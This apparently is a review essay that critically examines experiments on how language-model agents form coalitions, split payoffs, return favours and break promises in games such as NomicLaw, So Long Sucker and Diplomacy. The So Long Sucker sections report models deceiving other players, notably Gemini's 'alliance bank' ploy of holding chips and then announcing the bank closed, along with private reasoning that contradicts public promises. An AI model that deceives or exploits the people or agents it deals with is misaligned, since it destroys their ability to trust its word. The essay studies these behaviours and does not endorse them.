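An example in the paper's appendix shows that the equal split can determine whether any grouping is stable. A strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25. Together they earn 0.63, or about 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one and the strong one gains by leaving, so no grouping is stable. If the strong agent could keep the whole 0.63, the weak one would have no reason to join, and working separately would be stable.

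### What the stability rate measures

The main experiment used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B. In each episode they had a question to answer, and in each round they said whether they would rather stay in their group or switch. One agent could move per round. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

The study's own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, takes the agent through five steps: list each group's capabilities, look for complementary strengths, estimate performance, assess coordination costs, and state a preference. In one version, the agent must decide by its "per-capita expected value", which implies an equal split. The template in the appendix doesn't mention payoffs. In both versions, the agent can only choose between groups, not propose a share.

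There were 400 episodes in each of six conditions, or 2,400 in total:

| Condition | Nash-stable episodes | Same preference when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | not reported |
| Each agent joins the group that pays it most at once | 52.1% | 71% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several reasoning attempts and a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% |
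| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% |

These rates are hard to reconcile with the payoff formula. Under the formula, each of the six agents would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, and no member of a group could earn more than 0.20, so the only stable outcome is for everyone to work alone. Yet agents with the Coalition-of-Thought prompt split into 2.8 groups on average, so at most 36 per cent of episodes can have ended with all six alone. A payoff-maximising agent would therefore have left at least half of the groupings that the study counts as stable. The random baseline has the same problem. Six agents can form 203 different groupings, only one of which leaves everyone alone, so random groups should almost never be stable.

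The likely reason is that the experimenters tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, and took the majority of three answers. The 73.2 per cent is therefore the share of episodes in which the models said they were content. This also explains why stability rose almost exactly in line with the consistency of their answers. Arithmetic errors may have contributed. In one sample answer from the paper, an agent divides a value of 0.42 between two members and gets 0.14 each instead of 0.21. It also never considers working alone, for which the formula would give it 0.57.

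A more consistent model may well be useful to people building teams of agents, but the experiment provides no evidence on whether models favour equal shares. The stability figures also need some caution. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), gives the same 73.2, 58.4 and 41.8 per cent for a set of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. The earlier paper gives them for six agents and reports 82.3 per cent for four and 64.8 per cent for eight, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

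### Paying for help in the Escape Room

Agents can choose the split in the second study. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, designed a procedure that helps self-interested models agree on payments to each other. Their simplest test is the Escape Room, where one agent has to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door:

| Choices | Payoffs without a transfer | Payoffs with the proposed transfer |
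|---|---|---|
| One pulls the lever, the other takes the door | −1 for the lever, 10 for the door | 4.5 each |
| Both go for the door | −1 each | −1 each |
| Both pull the lever | −1 each | −1 each |

The agent at the door keeps all the gains unless it pays its helper. Hua and colleagues use the Shapley value to find a fair payment. They assume that each agent earns nothing alone and that the two together earn 10 − 1 = 9. An agent adds 0 if it joins first and 9 if it joins second, so its average contribution is 4.5. The agent at the door should therefore transfer 5.5 to its helper, so that each ends up with 4.5.

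The full procedure has these steps:

1. Before acting, each agent estimates what the group could earn by cooperating.
2. It judges whether its planned action helps or harms the others. If it helps, the agent asks for payment, and if it harms, the agent offers compensation.
3. The agents exchange proposals in a fixed format and accept, reject or counter them.
4. After the task, software functions calculate the total reward and each agent's contribution. A prompt then gives the agent its Shapley value and tells it to ask for or pay a reward on that basis.
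5. The agents negotiate the final shares, using these values as arguments.

In the Escape Room, the second step prompts the agent at the lever to ask for money, and the fourth suggests how much. (The formula printed for the fourth step is wrong. It uses an agent's contribution to the full group for every joining order, which would credit each agent with 9 when there are only 9 to share.)

Hua and colleagues tested four set-ups with DeepSeek-V3. Without negotiation, the agents consistently failed to escape. Plain negotiation, in which they shared their plans and payoffs, helped only occasionally. When the agents used only the first part of the procedure, which covers payment for help but not the Shapley calculation, they cooperated, but often on unequal terms that favoured whichever agent reached an agreement first. The full procedure brought both agents close to 4.5.

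The lopsided deals are the most interesting result on fairness norms, because the agents had a reason to pay each other but no formula for the amount, and they didn't reliably settle on equal gains. But even these agents may have had a hint. In their conference slides, Hua and colleagues give the prompt for this part as a request to "suggest a fair price redistribution", while the paper's version asks for an "appropriate" one.

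The close match under the full procedure is much less informative, because the agents had been given the target and because, with two agents who need each other, the Shapley value equals an equal split of the gains.

### Raid Battle and ChatDEV

Raid Battle is a fantasy game in which four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. A hero earns 2 points for attacking, but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or taunting, which draws the boss's attack onto the hero. The team also earns a shared reward for winning quickly with few deaths. Heroes who care only about their own points will attack too often and leave the team unprotected.

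The published results for this game don't include models without any negotiation, so plain negotiation has to serve as the baseline. These totals come from three games at each level:

| Boss's health | Team damage, plain negotiation | Team damage, full procedure | Taunts, plain negotiation | Taunts, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,224 to 1,602 | 2,052 to 2,104 | 1 | 17 |
| 2,500 | 1,256 to 2,194 | 2,525 to 2,603 | 2 | 21 |
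| 3,000 | 1,507 to 2,224 | 2,924 to 3,158 | 9 | 24 |

Teams with plain negotiation did enough damage to win in none of their nine games, while teams with the full procedure did so in eight of nine. The improvement in teamwork is large, but the sample is small. Under the full procedure, the heroes could expect payment for supporting the team and also had a more structured way to plan together, so we can't tell which made the difference.

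The heroes then divided the reward. Hua and colleagues compare the results with an "expected" share for each hero, which they present as support for the Shapley value. The expected shares fit a simpler rule, in which each hero's damage, healing and 300 points per taunt are added up and divided by the team's total. (One healing figure at the middle level appears to be in the wrong row.) This proportional split equals the Shapley value only if the heroes' contributions are additive, but here a taunt can keep a teammate alive to attack again.

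The expected shares were all between 22 and 30 per cent, so even an equal split would have come close. The table shows the average distance from the expected shares in percentage points:

| Boss's health | Without the Shapley calculation | Full procedure | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 2,500 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The full procedure did best at every level, though it barely beat an equal split at the middle one. Its prompts named the Shapley value and listed damage, healing and taunting as contributions to reward. The agents' success therefore shows that they could apply a rule and agree on the result, but not that they would have chosen the rule themselves.

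The third test, ChatDEV, simulates a software company with six roles, from chief executive to programmer. The agents built a body-mass calculator and a drawing app, then negotiated shares of the reward. Hua and colleagues compared these shares with ranges based on each role's code, decisions, documents and bug fixes.

Seven of the 12 shares were within the range, compared with four under an equal split. The largest miss was in the calculator project, where the chief technology officer received 25 per cent, more than twice the top of the range for that role. The programmer also received 25 per cent but should have received at least 31 per cent. Hua and colleagues describe the alignment for programmers and reviewers as near-perfect, which overstates it for this project.

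ChatDEV has no baseline without the procedure, so the procedure's effect is unknown. The negotiation over the drawing app does show that models can argue for very unequal shares. The programmer asked for up to 40 per cent, arguing that there would be no app without its work, and the chief executive started at 20 per cent. They settled on 35 per cent for the programmer and 5 per cent for the chief executive. But the agents argued about "marginal contributions", a term central to the procedure, so their reasoning is weak evidence of what they would have said without it.

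### Two questions to ask of any sharing experiment

When an experiment fixes how a coalition splits its payoff, the agents' choices may still show whom they want to join, but not how they want to share. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* has this limitation, as does the earlier self-play study that imposed equal splits on every coalition.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), by contrast, the models chose the split themselves. Pairs of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, shared resources such as wood and stone that each needed for its own projects. After exchanging messages, each agent could buy whatever it could afford, but both got nothing if together they asked for more than the supply. Some pairs defaulted to equal splits when another division would have earned more in total. Fairness is only one possible motive, since splitting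 equally is also an easy way to avoid exceeding the supply.

The other question is whether the prompt named a fairness concept, such as equal shares, the Shapley value or simply a "fair" price. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to divide goods among other people, so the models had nothing to gain. The models tended to maximise total value unless the prompt explicitly asked for fairness. In one example, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. The division with the highest total gives them 80 and 40, while a perfectly equal one gives them 35 each and leaves a good unused.

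When the models had to come up with the fairest division themselves, they rarely proposed the most equal one unless it had another advantage, such as leaving nobody envious. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred equal outcomes when they could pick from a menu.

When a prompt mentions fairness, a fair split is weak evidence of a model's own habits, but a selfish split would be quite revealing. The pirate game is more useful for studying those habits than either coalition study, because the proposer could choose any division and its instructions gave it only selfish goals.

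## Reciprocity and betrayal among language-model allies

In most of the experiments so far, players divide a payoff immediately. Allies can also repay each other over time. If Ana helps Ben win today, Ben can help Ana tomorrow, even if the rules don't let him share today's prize.

Reciprocity in a group means supporting those who supported you and punishing those who did not. These need separate evidence, because a player may return favours without punishing anyone who withholds them. Ana and Ben may keep helping each other because they want the same things, so to demonstrate reciprocity, an experimenter has to show that Ben would have acted differently if Ana had not helped him.

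### Voting for one another's laws

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure returned favours among language models. Its agents read about a legal dilemma, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a law, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. The agents can see all earlier proposals, votes and scores.

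An agent gets 10 points if its proposal wins, and agents get 5 each if the vote is tied or undecided. If all five members of a group vote for themselves, they tie and earn 25 points in total, but a clear win earns the group only 10. An agent that breaks the tie by voting for someone else gives that agent the win and gets nothing. Agents that cared only about points could therefore do well by always voting for themselves.

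Hota and Jokinen use two main measures of alliances:

- The Reciprocity Index is the share of opportunities in which an agent votes for someone who voted for it in the previous round.
- The Coalition Switch Rate is how often an agent moves into or out of the winning bloc (the agents who voted for the winning proposal) from one round to the next.

Suppose agent A has this record in a group of five:

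| Round | Who voted for A | A's vote | Winner | Was A in the winning bloc? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | C | Yes |
| 2 | D | B | B | Yes |
| 3 | D | D | E | No |
| 4 | Nobody | E | E | Yes |
| 5 | C | E | E | Yes |

A had three chances to return a vote. It repaid B in round 2 and D in round 3, but not D in round 4, so its Reciprocity Index is 2/3. Over four transitions between rounds, it left the winning bloc once and rejoined it once, so its Coalition Switch Rate is 1/2. The switch rate misses a lot. For example, A dropped C for B between the first two rounds, but this doesn't count as a switch because A was in the winning bloc both times.

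Hota and Jokinen tested ten open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. They ran groups of five copies of one model and groups of ten different models. The row for random voting is a simple calculation from the group sizes:

| Measure | Five copies of one model | Ten different models |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity Index | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Reciprocity Index if votes were random | 0.20 | 0.10 |
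| Coalition Switch Rate | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Votes that stayed the same from round to round | 57% | 28% |

Copies of the same model returned votes nearly three times as often as different models did, but part of this gap comes from group size. A random vote is twice as likely to reach a particular supporter in a group of five as in a group of ten. Identical models returned votes 2.3 times as often as expected by chance, and mixed models 1.6 times as often. Their switch rates were almost the same.

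Group size fully explains another contrast in the paper. Hota and Jokinen report that the network of votes was more than twice as dense among identical models (0.25 against 0.11) and take this as a sign of stronger mutual support. But each agent casts exactly one vote, so the density is always 1/4 with five agents and 1/9 with ten.

Hota and Jokinen also ran each dilemma only once with each group of identical models, compared with six times with the mixed group. They treat the single-run results as descriptive.

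### Returned favours or similar opinions?

Two agents that both want to make carmakers liable for collisions may vote for each other in every round because each favors the other's proposals. Each would have a Reciprocity Index of 1, even if neither considered who had voted for it.

This is a serious problem for the groups of identical models, whose members are likely to write similar laws. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that they did not check whether the proposals differed in substance or only in wording. Habit could also raise the index. Two agents that happen to support each other will keep doing so if they just repeat their votes, and identical models repeated more than half of theirs.

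Copies of Llama 2 voted for themselves 87 per cent of the time and copies of Qwen3 74 per cent, but the definition of the index doesn't make clear whether an agent that votes for itself twice in a row has returned a favour. If this counts, agents that keep voting for themselves would look highly reciprocal.

In the mixed group, self-votes ranged from 3 per cent for Gemma 3 to 44 per cent for Llama 3. Voting for others is a poor way to earn points under these rules, so the models were probably choosing laws they judged to be good, at least much of the time. This supports the explanation based on similar opinions.

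Hota and Jokinen describe the returned votes as tit-for-tat and write that diversity reduces "retaliatory voting", but their index measures only returned support. An agent with one vote per round must withhold it from all but one agent, so a missing vote is not evidence of punishment. A better test would show an agent the same proposals twice and change only the record of who had voted for that agent.

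Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, used this kind of control in a point-sharing game. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, and each agent saw a record of ten rounds in which players had divided points among their peers. In one version, Chen wrote the record so that each group generally favoured its own members, but one member of the agent's group had been stingy towards the agent and one outsider had been generous. The agent then had ten points to keep or give to these two players.

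Eleven of 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, by between 1.3 and 8.9 points on average. The four smallest models gave more to the stingy member of their own group. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured the outsider by 4 points, although it showed little favouritism when it had only watched each group favour itself. Similar opinions cannot explain these results, because the players had no opinions and Chen had scripted their behaviour. The agent also lost points by giving, so the results are much better evidence that models return favours than the votes in NomicLaw.

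The evidence on punishment is weaker. In another version, two members of an agent's own group repeatedly targeted it. The agent later divided ten points between one of them and an uninvolved outsider. On 14 of 15 models, the agent gave the offender about 0 points. On the stronger models, an apology or the return of the stolen points did not change this. But Chen's agents lost nothing by withholding points, whereas people who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game give up money to punish someone.

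### A game in which every alliance must end

Reciprocity is harder to sustain when allies know that only one of them can win. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik built this conflict into So Long Sucker, a four-player game they invented in 1950. (Shapley and Shubik are the pair who later applied the Shapley value to voting.)

De Carufel and Jerade (2024) describe the rules of *So Long Sucker*. In Nash's version, each player starts with seven chips of one colour. A player adds a chip to a pile or starts a new pile, and usually chooses who moves next. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player of that colour captures the pile, discards at least one chip and keeps the rest. A player who has to move but has no chips is out of the game unless someone donates one. The last player left wins.

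Players can make deals, but the rules do not enforce them. De Carufel and Jerade give an example in which Yellow is about to move and low on chips. Red asks Yellow to play a blue chip on an empty pile and pass the turn to Red. Red can then capture another pile, and promises to give Yellow the yellow chip in it. Red needs this help to be sure of the capture, but Yellow has to act first and trust Red to hand over the chip.

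### Four models in short and long games

In January 2026, a developer with the username lout332 had four language models play So Long Sucker against one another. The models could send public messages and use a tool to write private thoughts. Their play included both alliances and broken deals, but the numbers need caution because this was one person's informal project, published on a website and discussed on forums.

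The extended version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) gives these win rates. The numbers of games come from *SLS-Bench v1*, a later page of the same project:

| Model | 3 chips each (43 games) | 5 chips each (20 games) | 7 chips each (10 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% |

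The games lasted about 17 turns with three chips and 55 with seven. The developer concludes that Gemini's deception helps it win longer games. Gemini probably was better than the others at the longer games, because a player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win at least seven of ten only about once in 300 attempts. But ten games are too few to measure its advantage well (a 95 per cent interval for its win rate runs from roughly 40 to 89 per cent), and they don't show that deception caused it, since Gemini may just have followed the board better.

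The published figures also disagree. The original version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) counts 162 games and gives Gemini 90 per cent of the seven-chip wins and GPT-OSS 10 per cent. The extended version counts 146. Gemini's 16 games against copies of itself would explain the difference in the totals, but not the change in the win rates. The games in the table add up to 73, half of 146. The developer describes the rankings on the benchmark page as "not rigorous" because the models did not all face the same opponents under the same conditions.

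In its best-known trick, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", promised to donate them back later, and then announced that the bank had closed. The phrase "alliance bank" never appeared in games between four copies of Gemini. The copies instead talked about a fair "rotation" of turns, and the developer counted 377 mentions of it.

The evidence doesn't establish the developer's inference that Gemini cooperates when it expects others to reciprocate and exploits those it finds weak. Four copies of one model are likely to repeat each other's phrases, so a high count of a phrase may come from a single suggestion that caught on. The copies' roughly equal win rates of about 25 per cent don't show that they were cooperating either, because one of the four wins each game and their average must be 25 per cent however they play.

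### Games against people

The developer then opened the game to the public, with one person facing three language models. Between 19 January and 19 February 2026, people completed 605 games and won 535 of them, or 88.4 per cent. If all four players were equally good, people would have won about 25 per cent.

Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7 per cent of its games against people, which the developer contrasts with its 70 per cent against other models. But the three models in each game against people together took 11.6 per cent of the wins, or about 3.9 per cent each, so Gemini did about as well as the average model. The result shows that people were far better players than the models, but not that they saw through Gemini's lies in particular.

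People completed only a tenth of the sessions they started, and they may also have been more likely to finish games they were winning. The developer rejects this explanation because people had already been eliminated in only 0.7 per cent of the games they abandoned after playing at least one turn. But in 98 per cent of those games nobody had been eliminated, so this figure doesn't show who was ahead when the person left.

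One measure concerns moves instead of messages. When a model captured a pile and removed a chip, it targeted another model 86 per cent of the time and the person 14 per cent. The developer sees this as infighting that let people win. But each model had two other models and only one person to target, so random choices would give 67 per cent. The models still seem to have targeted one another more often than chance, and they did not unite against the person, who was usually winning.

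Readers on the forum Hacker News who tried the game reported more basic problems: models announced captures and then made different moves, praised captures that had not happened, or seemed unaware of recent turns. One reader found that a request for a donation stopped the game from continuing. This bug matters because donations are one of the main favours in So Long Sucker. lout332, in *Which AI Lies Best?* (2026), replied that the bug was fixed and acknowledged using language models to help write the website's text.

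Commenters also questioned whether the game measures deception. One noted on Hacker News that a player can do well without lying, by making no commitments and arguing openly from self-interest. Another, replying to the developer's LessWrong post *So Long Sucker* (2026), suggested that skilled players might make honest deals that openly include a chance of betrayal. A third complained that Kimi K2 kept losing track of who had which chips, and the developer agreed. Any promise it broke may therefore have been a mistake rather than a deception.

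### Learners that could not negotiate

In an earlier study, *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, Sharan and Adak (2024) used reinforcement learning to train three types of small neural network for 10,000 games. They removed negotiation and donations to make the game easier to learn, so a player who had to move without chips was always out. These changes may limit the agents' use as a baseline without human habits.

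The best type averaged 108 points out of a possible 200 or so, compared with −9 for random play. These points measure legal play rather than success in the game. The learners gained up to 5 points for each legal move, with smaller gains later on, and lost 5 for each illegal one. By that formula, a typical 61-step game with only legal moves earns about 190 points, whoever wins.

The scores therefore show mainly that the agents had learned most of the rules. They still made occasional illegal moves, and Sharan and Adak describe their play as reactive rather than strategic. Unlike the self-play learners in weighted voting games, these agents had no way to make agreements, so their games cannot show whether rewards alone would lead players to keep or break alliances.

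### Broken promises and betrayal

The So Long Sucker project counts phrases such as "as promised" and found 107 cases in which private thoughts contradicted public messages. Both counts cover what models wrote, so studying loyalty requires comparing each promise with the move that should have kept it. The developer plans to count broken deals in the next version of the benchmark.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, give indirect evidence that alliances can affect a model's moves. They had language models play Diplomacy with and without negotiation, and scored them on survival, territory and winning. Without negotiation, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With negotiation, o3 was on much better terms with the other players, but its lead was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from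 its allies. The lead might also have shrunk because Kimi K2 gained from negotiating, and the scores don't measure whether either model kept its promises. Comparing promises with moves would be a more direct test, but some broken promises could be mistakes, since the game software rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid.

A broken promise can also be harmless. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. One of their games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which everyone splits the bill equally, so each person is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' cost. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word 98 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 97 per cent. But the Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off, while the GPT agents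 ended up ordering expensive meals. The two models would look equally disloyal if judged only by how often they broke their word.

The private plans help to distinguish intended betrayal from a change of mind. In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had usually written beforehand that they would. How often they broke it depended heavily on the game, from never for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to nearly always for Llama in another. Because of this variation, behaviour in So Long Sucker, where the rules reward betrayal, is not good evidence of a model's general attitude to its allies.

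### No prize to share

So Long Sucker could not show whether a model divides payoffs fairly, even with perfect records of every promise, because the winner takes everything and cannot share the prize with an ally. To win, a player who wants equal shares has to outlast its final ally, just as a player who wants everything does.

Chips are not shares of the prize either. A player who donates half of its chips may be generous, or may need the other player alive for one more capture. The Hofstra version of the game gives each player 1 to 4 points depending on how long it lasts, but these amounts are also fixed, so players can compete only over who gets which amount. NomicLaw has the same limitation, because a winner cannot share its 10 points with the agents who voted for it.

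So Long Sucker would be much more useful for studying fairness if the last two players could agree on how to divide 100 units, and played on for the whole amount if they disagreed. The experimenter could then vary which player had more chips and whether the weaker one had helped the stronger one earlier. A stronger player that followed a norm of equal shares would always offer half, while one that returned favours would offer more if the weaker player had helped it.

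## Whether fair splitting comes from human text or later training

A chatbot may split a payoff equally because of the human writing it was trained on, because of post-training, or just because it picked a round number. No published study appears to separate the first two explanations by having a base model and its post-trained version divide a coalition's payoff. The closest comparisons test how well the two kinds of model predict people's choices, including choices in two-player bargaining.

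### Predicting people's decisions

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, using 10,050 decisions people made in four kinds of game. The people were playing against language models, usually without knowing it.

| Game | What the person decided | Human decisions | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the post-trained model did |
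|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a shrinking sum | Accept or reject a division | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to trust a seller and buy | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | Accept, reject or trade elsewhere | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | For example, cooperate or defect | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

None of the models played. Each read the record of a game up to a decision, and the experimenters noted how much probability it gave to each possible answer. The better model in a pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. (The totals differ because the experimenters dropped a pair from a game if either model put too little probability on valid answers, or if both predicted poorly.)

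The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models still won about five times as often as assistant models when both got plain text, and when both got the chat format that only the assistant models had been trained on. Asking the models to act as a fair-minded or selfish player also made almost no difference.

Post-trained models did better than base models when there was no history to go on. In the first round of bargaining they won 61 pairs to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. They also won 57 to 14 on 2,416 separate one-shot games, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to retaliation and bluffing, which raters don't reward and which matter more in longer games. Another possible explanation is that base models are better at picking up the pattern in a long record, because their whole training consists of continuing text.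 The study does not establish which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

The base models' advantage might not carry over to coalition games, because many of these games end with a single offer and a vote, which is more like the first round of bargaining than the fifth. Shapira and colleagues list coalition formation as something still to test.

A model's predictions can also correlate perfectly with human behaviour and still be wrong. Suppose people accept offers of 20, 40 and 50 out of 100 with probabilities of 10, 60 and 95 per cent. A model that predicts 55, 80 and 97.5 per cent gets the same correlation as a perfectly accurate one, although it predicts that people will accept the worst offer more than half the time. So a higher correlation shows that a model predicts which offers people prefer, but not that it correctly predicts how much unfairness they will tolerate.

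*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* uses a stricter measure, based on the probability that a model gave to the answer each person chose. If someone refuses the offer of 20, the accurate model, which gave refusal a 90 per cent chance, scores better than the other model, which gave it only 45 per cent. The data come from Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses.

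Base models again did better in nearly every direct comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These gaps are small but have grown. Among instruction-following Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Overconfidence alone can't explain the gap, because the post-trained models' most likely answers were less accurate than they would have been if only the models' confidence had changed.

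Most of this collection does not involve sharing money. The largest gaps were in reasoning problems and experiments on how people process language. The study is good evidence that post-training generally makes models less like people, but only indirect evidence about bargaining.

### Textbook play and generous play

These results might extend to fairness norms. If base models predict people better, while assistants follow the rules more closely, an assistant's generous split may come more from post-training than from human habit.

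One gap in the argument is that a model may not make the choice it predicts people would make. It can correctly predict that most people would refuse an offer of 20 out of 100 and still accept that offer when it plays for itself.

The other gap is that "the rulebook" has two meanings here. Shapira and colleagues call a model normative if it follows what raters approve of, such as cooperation and fairness, but their numerical test of the idea compares the models' predictions with Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution for selfish players. On the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). In the ultimatum game, moving towards equilibrium would make a model's offers stingier, while moving towards raters' preferences would make them more generous. The bargaining data can't show which of these happens,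 because the models only had to predict whether a person would accept an offer.

Direct measurements of giving suggest that some assistants are more generous than people. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 46.4 per cent of its money in the dictator game, in which the partner has no say. The study cites an average of about 28 per cent for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 fairly small open models in the ultimatum game. Seven offered between 47 and 51 per cent on average, while people offer about 40 per cent. The other five models ranged from 20 to 60 per cent, and only one matched the human average closely enough to pass the study's test.

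A model that had copied what people do in dictator games should give around 28 per cent, so the extra generosity is some evidence for post-training. But a base model learns from what people write, and people may well describe fairer splits than they make. Human text alone could therefore produce an answer near half.

### Choosing among learned patterns

Defenders of the human-text explanation can reasonably reply that post-training may only change which learned patterns a model expresses. Shapira and colleagues take this view, arguing that if post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, the assistants would have done worse everywhere, including on one-shot games and lotteries.

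They also cite a standard result about training on rewards with a penalty for straying too far from the base model. The best policy under such training is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives answer x, r(x) is the reward for that answer, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

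Here is what that could do to the large player's offer in the 2-1-1-1 game, with invented numbers:

| Division | Base model | Reward divided by β | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 20% | 4 | 73% |
| 75/25 | 50% | 2 | 25% |
| 99/1 | 30% | 0 | 2% |

The base model already produced all three divisions, but the equal split was the rarest. After later training, it became the usual one. Someone who saw only the finished assistant could not tell that its usual answer was once rare.

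This kind of training can't create an answer that the base model would never give, but a base model gives almost any answer at least a tiny probability. A large enough reward can turn a one-in-a-thousand answer into the most common one. Whether post-training selected or created the habit of splitting fairly is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody has published how often a base model splits a coalition's payoff equally.

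The closest thing to a measurement comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked at which action a model leaned towards at each layer. Llama-3-8B leaned towards defecting through the first three quarters of its layers. Its probability of cooperating then rose sharply to 95 per cent near the end and fell to 39 per cent at the final layer. Two larger models showed a similar late rise but ended at 59 and 82 per cent.

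In a comparison with a base model, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the push towards cooperation was there before instruction training, which adjusted it but did not create it. This is the best support here for the reply. However, it concerns an internal signal in one two-player game, and the link between that signal and actual play is shaky. They argue that the final reading tracks how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step. But Llama-3-70B, with the highest reading, defected in nearly every round in that mode. (They describe its distance of zero from the selfish equilibrium as full cooperation, when by their own definition it means the opposite.)

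Post-training can also make models more human-like. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* includes a test of Centaur, a model trained further on human responses from psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's responses better on tasks it had not seen, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Whether post-training makes models more or less human-like seems to depend on what it rewards.

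### Generosity inside one model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examines how an assistant produces a generous answer. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of dictator-game prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find 2,048 features that differed consistently between the two versions.

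To test whether these features matter, the researchers copied their activity from one prompt into the other. The group with the largest effect was more active on multi-step reasoning problems than on simple judgements. Setting these features to their "selfish" values while the model answered the generous prompt cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with the features linked to simple judgements cut it by 1 point, and with a random selection of features by 0.6 points.

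The researchers then combined the features into one adjustment and applied it while the model answered a neutral prompt. This also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In the trust game, where the model invests money with a partner who may return some of it, the model normally invested 16 per cent. Adjusting it towards generosity raised this to 43 per cent, and the opposite adjustment lowered it to 3 per cent. In the ultimatum game, the adjustment changed both the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept. The adjustment had almost no effect on three number puzzles, so it doesn't simply raise every number the model gives.

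This shows that the model has internal features that control giving across several games, but not where they came from, because the researchers studied only the assistant. Some of the features promote words such as "split" and "equal", and others promote "zero" and "minimal", so selfish options clearly remain after post-training. But the researchers found the features by contrasting generous and selfish prompts, so it's unsurprising that they found both kinds.

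The default behaviour is more informative. With no instruction about character, the model gave 46.4 per cent, close to the 49.1 per cent it gave as a "generous decision maker" and far from the 22.1 per cent it gave as a selfish one. This fits the idea that post-training brings out a generous character from the many in the text. The trust game fits less well, because the model invested about a third as much as people, who invest about half their money. A model with a general concern for others should not give away nearly half its money when it can expect nothing back, but keep most of it when the partner can repay it.

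### Differences between developers

If generosity came only from human writing, models from different developers should behave roughly alike, since they learn from broadly similar text. The 25 models Affonso tested did behave similarly in coordination games and auctions, but their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate around 37 per cent of the time in one-shot versions of these games.

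Some of these comparisons are less fair than others because the 16 cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the nine leading models faced only the fixed strategies. Most Claude models cooperate with cooperators and rarely with defectors, so their cooperation rates depend on their opponents. Affonso reports that the four larger Claude models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time and the two small Haiku models only 39 to 40 per cent, and suggests that cooperation grows with a model's capacity. But of these six, only the Haiku models played other language models, many of which defected, and that could explain part of the gap.

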